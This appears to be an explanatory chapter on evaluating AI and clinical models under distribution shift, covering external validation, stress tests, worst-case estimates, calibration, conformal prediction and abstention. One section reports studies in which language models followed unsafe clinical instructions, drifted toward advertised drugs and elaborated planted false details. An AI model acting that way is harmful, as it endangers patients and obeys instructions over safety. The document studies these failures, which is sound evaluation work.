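Image-reading tools can lose accuracy too. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial Aidoc tool for detecting neck fractures on scans. The tool found about 90% of fractures in one large study and 55% in a later evaluation in ordinary use.

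### Sepsis Watch

A model's performance does not always fall much at a new site. Duke University trained its Sepsis Watch model on patients seen at its own hospital between October 2014 and December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, reports results for 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four departments, compared with 0.882 on held-out patients at Duke and 0.943 on Duke patients from a later period. The model did about equally well for Black and White patients.

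These figures can't show that Sepsis Watch is better than Epic's first model, which Wong and colleagues had tested on admitted patients in 2021. The Ohio study included everyone who stayed in an emergency department for at least an hour, so many of them were probably easy to tell apart from septic patients. It also used the sepsis definition that Duke had used to develop the model. The model's alerts came about four hours on average before patients met that definition, but the preprint does not compare the alert times with when doctors first suspected sepsis. Many of the researchers worked at Duke, so an independent test would add confidence.

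Valan and colleagues set the sepsis model's threshold separately for each department so that 20% of alerts would be correct. The model then caught 76%, 71% and 61% of sepsis cases at three departments, but only 27% at the standalone department in Green, even though its AUROC was the highest there (0.960). A likely reason is that sepsis was rarer in Green, so the threshold had to be higher to keep 20% of alerts correct. Comparing departments by AUROC alone would have wrongly suggested that the alerts would be most useful in Green.

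### Random splits and held-out people

Developers can run something like an external validation on their own data by holding out a whole hospital, device or person instead of randomly selected records. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, compared the two methods in two underground mines in Germany. Their models used a smartphone's magnetic sensor to locate a person in the mine, which could help someone who is lost, since satellite navigation does not work there.

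In the first mine, researchers trained 112 model designs using three kinds of data split. For each place, they measured precision, the share of a model's identifications of that place that were correct, and then averaged it over all places.

| Held-out data | Median precision |
|---|---|
| Random selection of recordings | 0.99 |
| A phone absent from training | 0.80 |
| A person and a phone absent from training | 0.53 |

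Platte and colleagues compared each design's precision on a random split with its precision on a new phone and on a new person. The random split overstated precision by a median of 0.14 for a new phone and 0.41 for a new person. The pattern was the same at the second mine, where the best model's precision fell from over 0.99 on the random split to 0.83 for a new phone and 0.61 for a new person.

Much of the overstatement came from near-duplicates. The models read the sensor data in overlapping windows of up to 14 seconds. At the closest spacing, each window began a fiftieth of a second after the previous one, so neighbouring 14-second windows shared 99.86% of their data. A random split put almost identical windows in both the training and test sets. A hospital tool that scores patients every 15 minutes has the same problem if its developer splits the data by reading rather than by patient.

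The 0.41 figure should not be applied to other fields. Only two people had walked the first mine, so the models were trained on one and tested on the other. Part of the loss may come from this small, uniform training set. The result is still good reason to be wary of random splits, because the loss appeared in both mines and in nearly all the designs.

Platte and colleagues also returned to the first mine 34 months later with a newer phone, carried by the person whose walks they had held out. They ran the old models unchanged. Over 299 repeated trainings, about 95% of the models reached a precision of at least 0.39 for the places that were still accessible. A precision of 0.39 is about 16 times what guessing would achieve. The models still had some value, but far less than one would have expected from the original random split.

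### Does the best model stay the best?

Shift benchmarks extend this kind of test to many datasets. WILDS has ten datasets, each with a naturally occurring shift between sites, devices or periods. Platte and colleagues cite it as evidence that accuracy in the old setting is systematically higher than accuracy in the new one. TableShift applies a similar design to tables of records, which most clinical risk tools use.

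A test in the old setting could still be useful if it ranked models correctly for the new one. Experiments with image classifiers have often found that models with higher accuracy in the old setting also have higher accuracy in the new one, even when nearly all of them lose some accuracy. Where this holds, a developer could choose the best model from ordinary test results and accept that its score would fall. Epic's two sepsis models fit this pattern. The second had better figures in the company's own tests and also did better at all four health systems, although local tuning may have helped it.

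The pattern did not hold in the first mine. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the designs in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Across all 112 designs, the correlation between the random split and the tests on a new phone or person was about 0.3, but it was close to zero without the 16 designs that failed in every test. Among the 83 designs that scored above 0.95 on the random split, it was −0.56 for a new phone and −0.65 for a new person, so designs that scored higher on the random split tended to do worse on the other two tests. The rankings for a new phone and a new person agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89.

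One cause was information that helped only in the old setting. Adding the phone's tilt to one set of inputs raised precision by 0.17 on the random split but lowered it by 0.09 on a new phone. Tilt probably helped the models recognise a particular recording, because it depends on how a person holds the phone as well as on the place. Antibiotic orders could have a similar effect in a sepsis tool. They predict sepsis well in a hospital where doctors order them only on strong suspicion, but less well where doctors order them freely. A tool that relies on them could perform better than another tool in the first hospital and worse in the second.

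Ordinary test scores are therefore a reasonable guide to the best model if the candidates all learn much the same relations and differ only in how well they learn them. If some rely on local habits, the developer needs results from another setting to choose between them. Even with a reliable ranking, the developer can't estimate how accurate the best model will be after the shift unless someone has already measured other models in the new setting.

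### What another site can show

A poor result at a second hospital shows that the tool's accuracy depends on something that differs between the two hospitals, provided that the test used a suitable outcome and the right patients. A third hospital may then decide to test the tool before buying it. A good result is weaker evidence because the test covers only the differences between those two hospitals.

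The results from the nine hospitals that tested Epic's first sepsis model show how misleading a test at a single site can be. The model's average AUROC was 0.65. If the nine were a random sample of hospitals and the results followed a bell curve, the AUROC at a tenth hospital would have a 95% chance of falling between about 0.49 and 0.82. That range runs from no better than guessing to the top of Epic's claim. The confidence interval that Patel and colleagues gave for the pooled result, 0.61 to 0.70, is much narrower because it estimates the average across hospitals, while a buyer wants to know how the model will perform at one particular hospital.

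Adding test sites helps most when they differ in ways likely to affect the tool's performance. For a sepsis tool, two cancer centres and two small community hospitals would reveal more than four similar teaching hospitals. A buyer can then look for the site most like its own hospital. Testing on data from a later period at the same hospital checks for the effects of other changes, such as new treatments, equipment and recording habits.

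None of these choices adds a kind of case that has not yet occurred anywhere, such as COVID-19 before the pandemic. Once the disease arrived, researchers could test existing tools on patients who had it. Patel and colleagues list three such results for Epic's deterioration tool, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care. At the University of Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 in one group of COVID-19 patients and 0.79 in another, close to the 0.80 for other patients there. A third study found 0.63 in 500 patients.

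The Michigan results are encouraging for tools that use familiar signs to predict a familiar event, such as a patient's decline, even when the disease is new. The third result is a reason for caution, and the groups were small. In one of the Michigan studies, 21% of COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4% of other patients, so a risk estimate based on earlier patients could have been far too low even where the ranking of patients by risk remained accurate.

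## Stress tests and worst-case estimates

Developers often have no data from the place where people will use a system. In a stress test, an evaluator creates different conditions by altering cases or by selecting ones that are difficult or unlike the training data. For a worst-case estimate, the evaluator uses the existing test data to find the mix of cases on which the system would do worst.

### Models that tie on the ordinary test

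Ordinary test scores are not enough to choose a model, because the same data and training method can produce many models that score equally well on held-out cases but behave differently in stress tests. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this underspecification and reports it in medical imaging, language processing and risk prediction from health records. Sometimes the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

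Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a skin cancer classifier, each from a different random start, and every copy misclassifies 8% of the held-out test photographs. Some copies may rely mostly on a mole's colour and others on its outline. Colour and outline nearly always agree in the test photographs, so the copies have the same error rate. Different lighting changes the colours, and the error rate might then be 10% for one copy and 25% for another. The developer cannot choose between the copies using the ordinary scores alone, but can find the difference by altering the colours in the test photographs.

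### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. Suppose a developer takes X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one hospital and X-rays of other patients from a second hospital, and each hospital prints its own style of lettering in the corner. A model can separate the two groups by the lettering without using the lungs. The held-out images come from the same two hospitals, so the model scores very well on them. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues documented shortcuts in AI systems that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

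The evaluator can test for this shortcut by swapping the lettering between the two sets of images. The swap doesn't change anyone's diagnosis, so the correct answers are still known. If the model is wrong on 2% of the original images and 40% of the altered ones, the swap changed its answer for at least 38% of patients. If the error rate stays at 2%, the model probably doesn't depend on the lettering, but it may depend on something else that differs between the hospitals, such as image brightness or patients' posture.

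### Searching for the worst mix of cases

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, developed a method that needs no altered cases and no data from a new site. The evaluator sorts the variables into three groups: those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), those whose distribution may change (W), and the rest (V). The joint distribution then splits into three factors:

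P(V, W, Z) = P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(V | W, Z)

Only the middle factor may change. For example, to study how doctors order a blood test, the evaluator would put the decision to order it in W and the patient information they base that decision on in Z. The evaluator also chooses a subpopulation size, such as 40% of the test cases. The method then finds the subpopulation of that size with the highest average loss, among those where Z has the same distribution as in the full sample.

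In an invented example, a diagnostic tool errs on 13% of 1,000 patients. The evaluator looks for the 400 patients on whom the tool performs worst, with the constraint that age must stay fixed but whether a blood test is ordered may change.

| | All patients | Errors | Worst 400 | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, tested | 400 | 20 (5%) | 100 | 5 |
| Younger, untested | 100 | 10 (10%) | 100 | 10 |
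| Older, tested | 400 | 60 (15%) | 100 | 15 |
| Older, untested | 100 | 40 (40%) | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 400 | 70 (17.5%) |

Half of the 1,000 patients are older, so half of the 400 must be too. Within each age group, the search takes all 100 untested patients, on whom the tool does worse, and fills the remaining places with tested ones. The resulting group represents a hospital that tests 50% of its patients instead of 80%, where the tool would err on 17.5% of patients.

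The size of the selected subset limits how much the mix of patients can change. If 40% of the sample is selected, a kind of patient can become at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common within its age group, so the untested share can rise from 20% to 50%. If 20% is selected, every selected patient is untested and the error rate is 25%. This method is importance weighting that uses the least favourable weights within a limit, instead of weights estimated from a known destination.

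If age could change as well, the search would select 400 older patients, 100 of them untested, and the error rate would be 21.3%. That would be the wrong estimate for a hospital that expects the same patients but fewer blood tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues found this difference with a real diagnostic model. The worst 60% of cases had a very different age distribution from the full sample when they let all the patients' features shift, but the same age distribution when they let only test ordering shift.

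The method selects patients by the expected error for their values of W and Z, rather than by whether the tool got them wrong. In the example, selecting only the tool's errors would produce a group of 130 patients with a 100% error rate, but many of those errors are due to chance, and no hospital would admit only patients affected by them. With many variables, a second model has to estimate the expected error. The evaluator fits this model on one part of the test data, uses it to select patients in another part, and corrects the estimate with those patients' actual errors. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the uncertainty then shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so quadrupling the cases halves it.

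The estimate also assumes that the tool's error rate for each combination of W and Z stays the same. In the first hospital, doctors may skip the blood test for patients who look well. A hospital that skips it because the laboratory is overloaded will have sicker untested patients, and the tool may do worse on them than the table suggests. Avoiding this problem requires including the doctors' reasons for ordering the test in Z, but the records may not contain those reasons.

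Worst-case estimates can also be too pessimistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) examines an example in which the share of sick patients stays fixed while test ordering may change. The worst case is always a hospital that tests more healthy patients and fewer sick ones. At the extreme, it tests all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, which no real hospital would do. The paper proposes describing the possible shifts with a few parameters and searching only over plausible values. In the invented example, an evaluator might let the testing rate vary between 60% and 90% in both age groups, which gives an error rate between 11.5% and 16%. This range is more useful to a buyer than the 25% for a hospital that tests nobody, but the evaluator has to know which testing rates are plausible.

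Both methods still require overlap between test and deployment conditions. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care.

### The RISED framework

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, combined several checks into one set of tests for decision-support systems. The name stands for its five dimensions:

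- Reliability is how rarely small changes to the inputs, such as added noise, flip a decision.
- Inclusivity is how similar the model's AUROC and calibration are across groups of patients.
- Sensitivity is how many decisions flip when the decision threshold moves. (It is unrelated to the share of ill patients whom a tool flags.)
- Equity is how well the scores match a separate measure of medical need.
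- Deployability covers the model's speed and the consistency of its explanations.

A model passes a test if the whole 95% confidence interval is on the right side of a preset limit, and fails if the whole interval is on the wrong side. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive. Equity has no pass or fail grade because the result depends too much on how the evaluator measures need.

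To measure threshold flips, the evaluator moves the threshold from 50% to each of 17 values between 10% and 90% and counts the patients whose classification changes. For example, a patient with a score of 30% triggers no alert at a threshold of 50% but triggers one at 25%. The result is the largest share of patients whose classification changes at any of the 17 values, and the limit is 10%.

Bellibatlu and colleagues applied the tests to one synthetic and six real health datasets, and to three datasets on credit and income. They trained a new model on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the other 20%. The table leaves out the synthetic data and a heart disease dataset with only 61 test patients.

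| Prediction and data | AUROC | Flipped by small input changes | Largest AUROC gap between groups | Flipped by moving the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission, US hospitals | 0.636 | 0.04% | 0.262 | 49.1% |
| Heart disease, 2024 interviews | 0.836 | 1.1% | 0.328 | 22.5% |
| Diabetes, 2023 interviews | 0.839 | 1.7% | 0.183 | 32.5% |
| Diabetes, 2021–2023 examinations | 0.964 | 2.7% | 0.075 | 9.8% |
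| Heart disease, 2024 telephone survey | 0.767 | 3.6% | 0.233 | 64.2% |
| Credit risk, Germany | 0.655 | 0.9% | 0.059 | 88.5% |
| Income, older US census data | 0.890 | 1.2% | 0.108 | 33.9% |
| Income, newer US census data | 0.866 | 2.1% | 0.053 | 39.4% |

All eight models passed the test of small input changes. Seven failed the threshold test, and the result for the eighth, which was built on medical examinations, was inconclusive. Five failed the test for gaps between groups, and the results for the other three were inconclusive.

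The threshold failures are less alarming than they look. The flip rate is the share of patients whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one, so it is a poor guide to whether a model is accurate. If a model gives everyone a 20% risk and 20% of them turn out to be ill, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% flips every decision. A model that assigned 0% or 100% at random would have no flips. In the synthetic data, moving the threshold by five percentage points flipped only about 2% of decisions, compared with 19.9% for the largest move. The flip rate is still a useful warning about alert numbers, because hospitals do sometimes use very different thresholds, as Michigan and Emory did with Epic's revised sepsis model.

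Passing a test with small input changes can be just as uninformative. Only 7.5% of people in the 2024 interviews had heart disease, so probably few of their scores were close enough to 50% for a little noise to change the decision.

The tests also involved little distribution shift, since each model's test cases came from the same source as its training data. The only changes to the inputs were random noise and slightly rescaled ages. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the noise a baseline and advise evaluators to imitate changes that will occur at the deployment site, such as new diagnosis codes or units of measurement.

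They attribute the 64.2% flip rate in the telephone survey to the removal of questions about blood pressure and cholesterol from the 2024 questionnaire. That is plausible because both are strong predictors of heart disease, but they did not measure the effect of the removal separately. An evaluator could do so by deleting the two answers from a dataset that has them, retraining the model and comparing the results.

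### Altered cases for language models

A language model reads free text, so an evaluator can alter a case in many more ways. For example, the evaluator can keep the medical facts fixed and change something that should not affect the advice. If the advice changes, the evaluator has found a fault without needing to know the best treatment, because two different answers to the same medical question can't both be the model's best advice. This test doesn't catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time.

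Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, have run several tests of this kind. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports on a test in which nine language models received 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models sometimes changed their advice on urgency, tests or treatment even though the clinical details were identical. In another test, 12 models answered 33 cases with and without a clearly labelled drug advertisement before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses with the advertisement and 35% without it, according to Singh's *Your AI Health Advice May Be Influenced by Drug Ads, Study Finds*. In four cases the share rose from 0% to 100%. The advertisements did not clearly make the models recommend unsuitable drugs more often, so the shift was mostly between treatments a doctor might reasonably choose.

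Wording can also matter. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) examined how non-clinical information in patients' messages affects models' clinical decisions. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted invented details in clinical prompts to see whether models would repeat or elaborate on them.

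Evaluators can also change a familiar question so that its correct answer changes. Researchers at Mount Sinai tried this with well-known ethical dilemmas and found that models may give the familiar answer even when it overlooks a critical detail. With exam questions, an evaluator can replace the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that remembers the original question may then choose a wrong option that resembles the original answer. People may also find the altered question harder, so a drop in the model's score is more informative if doctors answer the same questions.

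Exam questions supply everything needed for an answer, but real cases are often incomplete. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* tested open models on thousands of real cases and varied the prompts and the order and amount of information. No model consistently matched clinicians' accuracy across all the diseases tested, and the models did worse when they had to gather the information themselves. The study is from 2024, so its accuracy figures no longer describe current models, but evaluators can apply its method to any of them.

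### Unsafe instructions and safety reminders

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), in *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, tested whether models would follow an instruction that could harm a patient. In one case, the patient's chart recommended repeat blood tests within a week, but the instruction was to skip them to reduce workload. The model chose among two harmful actions and two safe ones, such as asking a senior clinician. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026 and in *Communications Medicine* that September.

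The researchers gave 20 models 601 cases: 501 variants of 50 written scenarios and 100 cases from real discharge recommendations. They presented each case neutrally and under six kinds of pressure, such as an order from a superior or a threat. They also ran each version with and without a short reminder to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with policy or patient safety. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced harmful AI choices* adds that the researchers used three wordings of the reminder and shuffled the answer options, which keeps a preference for the first option from distorting the result.

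| Harmful choices | No reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios (501 cases) | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Discharge recommendations (100 cases) | 46.6% | 24.5% |
| All 601 cases | 16.6% | 10.1% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of cases. If half of the cases had been discharge recommendations, the harmful share would have been 28.6% without a reminder and about 16% with one. The type of case mattered far more than the pressure. Without a reminder, an order from a superior raised the rate of harmful choices only slightly, from 14.3% under the neutral framing to 16.0%. The main problem was therefore that models followed unsafe instructions even under the neutral framing.

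The reminder helped 19 of the 20 models, according to Market Business News. But it was an instruction to verify or escalate, and the safe options included doing so. Every case contained an unsafe request, so a model that escalated everything would have scored perfectly. A hospital would also need to know how often the reminder makes a model verify or escalate safe instructions, since staff may start to ignore a system that does so constantly.

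The study produced about 10.1 million answers, but they cover only 601 cases, which come from 150 underlying scenarios and recommendations. Each case appears 16,800 times because 20 models answered it ten times under each combination of seven framings, three wordings of each framing, and four reminder conditions (three reminder wordings and no reminder).

Repeating a test shows how consistent a model is. Market Business News reports that the model gave the same category of response every time in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs. In the other groups, the category changed at least once, sometimes between safe and harmful. If a model makes a harmful choice in 10% of runs, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten runs have a 35% chance of missing it.

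Omar and colleagues did not give the cases to clinicians, so the study can't show whether clinicians would have refused more often. It also used multiple-choice questions outside any working hospital system, and its percentages do not estimate harm to patients.

### Failures that nobody imagined

Evaluators choose the alterations in a stress test, so they may find only the failures they can imagine. For example, an evaluator who never thinks of the lettering on an X-ray won't test the system with different lettering. Defenders of worst-case searches can reply that the evaluator only has to specify what may change, and the search then finds the harmful change.

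A search for worst cases may find a combination of known factors that nobody had considered, since 20 yes-or-no facts about patients can combine in more than a million ways. But the evaluator has to specify those facts, and the data must record them. A search over age and test orders can't reveal that a tool fails with a new brand of monitor if every patient in the data had the old one.

Naming more variables leaves the evaluator with less to imagine but makes the estimate less useful. The search can combine more unfavourable changes, including some that would never occur together, so the estimate becomes more pessimistic. The estimate also needs more test cases, because fewer patients fall into each combination. If the evaluator lets everything change, almost any system would fail in the worst case, so the test reveals little about which one to buy.

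Altering cases, unlike searching existing ones, can create inputs that never occurred. An evaluator can delete a blood result from every record even if the hospital has always measured it, and doesn't have to predict why it might be missing. A cyberattack, a shortage of chemicals and a laboratory strike would all have the same effect on the tool's inputs, so one test covers all three. The method relies on the patients' diagnoses staying the same, so it can't produce realistic cases of a new disease.

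A worst-case estimate suits war better than an average does, because an enemy can look for the situation that a system handles worst. But the estimate covers only tactics that change the mix of situations already in the data. It does not cover, for example, an enemy disguising a missile launcher as a type of lorry absent from the data.

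## Tests of whether a system recognises unfamiliar cases

A system that fails on a novel case does less harm if it warns the user that the case is unfamiliar. The cyclone models trained without strong storms gave no such warning, because their forecasts all agreed on a moderate storm. Developers can produce such warnings in several ways, and evaluators can test these methods before release if they can find suitable unfamiliar cases.

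### Signals of unfamiliarity

The simplest signal that a case is unfamiliar is the probability a system already gives with its answer. A doctor has less reason to rely on a classifier that rates a nodule 55% likely to be malignant than on one that rates it 98% likely. But this probability reflects only how likely the system rates each available answer relative to the others. A classifier that sorts scans into benign and malignant has to divide 100% between the two even when given a photograph of a shoe, and it may rate the photograph 99% likely to be benign.

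Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starts. Training pushes the models towards the same answers on familiar cases, but their answers tend to differ on unfamiliar ones. However, they can agree on a wrong answer if they all rely on the same shortcut.

A developer can also measure how far a case lies from the training data, usually by comparing the numbers the model computes internally for that case with those for the training cases. This can flag an unfamiliar case even when the model gives a confident answer. But it may also flag a scan from a new machine that the model reads correctly, or miss a new disease because its cases lie close to those of a known one.

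A user can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage, or a program can ask it the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the answers are correct, because a model that has learned a false statement can repeat it ten times.

### How calibration changes under shift

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into bands by stated probability and find the gap in each band between the average probability and the share of correct predictions. They then average the gaps, weighting each band by its share of all predictions. Suppose a tool is 90% confident on 600 cases and right on 540 of them, and 70% confident on 400 cases and right on 240. The gaps are 0 and 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

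In the standard early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts a model's probabilities to fit held-out cases, worked well on undistorted images, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably under strong distortion. Ensembles held up best, and five models provided most of the benefit. When models trained on handwritten digits were given images that weren't digits, most methods still produced high confidence.

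An ensemble can lose its calibration too. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, built a five-model ensemble from 5,000 ultrasound images and applied it unchanged to 614 images from another dataset. The ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.787. Label shift does not explain the lower AUROC, but it probably explains part of the rise in ECE, because 71% of the nodules in the first dataset were malignant, compared with 38% in the second.

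### Confidence in language models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest margin, one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Overconfidence on difficult questions is a concern when conditions differ from the test, because unfamiliar cases are often difficult.

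Some newer models are much better calibrated. For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, a quarter of them practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores (lower is better), 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a human volunteer. On the unanswerable questions, models tended to state 25% confidence, which is correct for a random guess among four options. But five of the 15 models scored worse overall than if they had guessed at random and stated 25% confidence every time, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models.

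Models also differ in calibration on longer research tasks. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was about 98% confident and about 82% accurate, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

Unsolved mathematical problems come closer to novel cases, because no model can have memorised the solutions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 that remained after checks, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). It settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Its estimates had some value for ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. Given only nine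 successes, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

If this pattern holds elsewhere, a hospital could use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check first, but not as the probability that an answer is right. Confidence can also be a poor guide to which answers need checking. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared three models with a panel of dermatologists. On 318 cases, each model's average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and barely varied from case to case. It correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' own confidence (0.05 to 0.18), so a clinic that referred patients whenever a model reported low confidence would miss many of the cases that dermatologists found difficult.

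Asking a model for a percentage may not be the best way to measure its uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activations contain well-calibrated information about accuracy that their stated confidence hardly reflects. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers. On questions in languages not used for calibration, this method had an expected calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give better confidence estimates, and their calibration also improved on two unfamiliar question sets, though it was still imperfect.

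### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range of values, or a set of possible answers, that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one. In the simplest version, split conformal prediction, the developer:

1. trains a model, μ₀, on part of the data;
2. runs it on n other cases with known outcomes and records the size of each error, |Y − μ₀(X)|;
3. chooses the share of misses to allow, α, and uses the errors to set the width of the interval.

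For a new case x, the interval is

μ₀(x) ± Quantile(1 − α; |Y₁ − μ₀(X₁)|, …, |Yₙ − μ₀(Xₙ)|, ∞)

The infinite value stands in for the new case's unknown error. The quantile is the kth smallest value in the list, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

Suppose a tool predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and its errors on nine patients are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.1 days. For an 80% interval, k = 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.0. If the tool predicts five days for a new patient, the interval runs from three to seven days.

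The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten patients is equally likely. The new patient's error is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a poor model produces wider intervals. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than i.i.d., but distribution shift normally breaks it.

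In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restored the guarantee under covariate shift by giving each error the importance weight q(x)/p(x), the ratio of the two densities. The infinite value gets the new patient's weight. The interval then uses the smallest error for which the errors of that size or smaller together carry at least 1 − α of the total weight.

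In the example, suppose the patients with the two largest errors are over 65 and the other seven are younger. Older patients made up 25% of the original population but make up 40% at a new hospital. Each older patient therefore gets a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, and each younger patient gets 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. For a new older patient, the errors up to 2.0 days carry 69% of the total weight and those up to 3.1 days carry 85%, so the interval widens to 5 ± 3.1 days. If 60% of patients at the new hospital were older, all nine errors together would carry only 78%, less than the required coverage, and the interval would be infinite. The weight is undefined for a kind of patient absent from the original population, so the method cannot give a useful interval for such a patient.

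Tibshirani and colleagues tested ordinary and weighted 90% prediction intervals on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections. The ordinary intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after a simulated covariate shift. After the shift, the weighted intervals contained it 90.8% of the time when the weights used the true ratio of test to training densities, and 91.0% when they used an estimated ratio. These are good results, but the researchers created the shift by resampling their own data, so the shifted cases stayed within the range of the original data. The coverage guarantee also strictly requires the true ratio.

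The guarantee also applies only on average across all cases, so it can hold even if every interval for a rare kind of patient is wrong. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no method can guarantee the same coverage for every input value, whatever the data, unless its intervals have infinite average length.

### Abstention

A very wide interval is of little use to a doctor. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recommends that a system abstain when its interval is that wide, which means declining to answer and passing the case to a person. To test abstention, the evaluator sorts the test cases by the system's confidence and calculates the error rate on only the most confident ones. Repeating this for every cut-off gives the risk–coverage curve, a plot of the error rate against the share of cases answered. Suppose a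 tool errs on 100 of 1,000 cases, but on only 32 of the 800 on which it is most confident. Answering just those 800 cuts the error rate from 10% to 4%. If the tool's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the rate would stay at about 10%.

Sadib and colleagues compared several confidence signals by the area under this curve, which is roughly the average error rate across all cut-offs. The highest class probability was best at finding errors on the original dataset, at 0.031, while their chosen main signal, a more elaborate measure of disagreement, was worst, at 0.045.

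The ensemble used the disagreement measure to decide which images to refer to a radiologist. It also referred images with intermediate probabilities, and recommended for or against a biopsy on the rest. In the table, advice counts as wrong if it recommends a biopsy for a benign nodule or advises against one for a malignant nodule.

| | Original dataset | New dataset, same rule | New dataset, stricter rule |
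|---|---|---|---|
| Images passed to a radiologist | 31% | 63% | 84% |
| Wrong advice on the remaining images | 5% | 37% | 22% |

The ensemble responded to the shift by withholding advice on twice as many images under the same rule, but the advice it still gave was wrong about eight times as often. All the errors on the new dataset were recommendations for unnecessary biopsies. The share of biopsy recommendations that were correct fell from 95% to 62%. The lower share of malignant nodules in the new dataset would alone have reduced it only to about 83%.

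*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar problem in experiments that included cancer images from another hospital. As the shift grew, a system's accuracy on the cases it answered fell further below the best possible for that share of cases, whatever the share, because abstention no longer separated easy cases from difficult ones.

Language models often answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, and larger models did little better than smaller ones.

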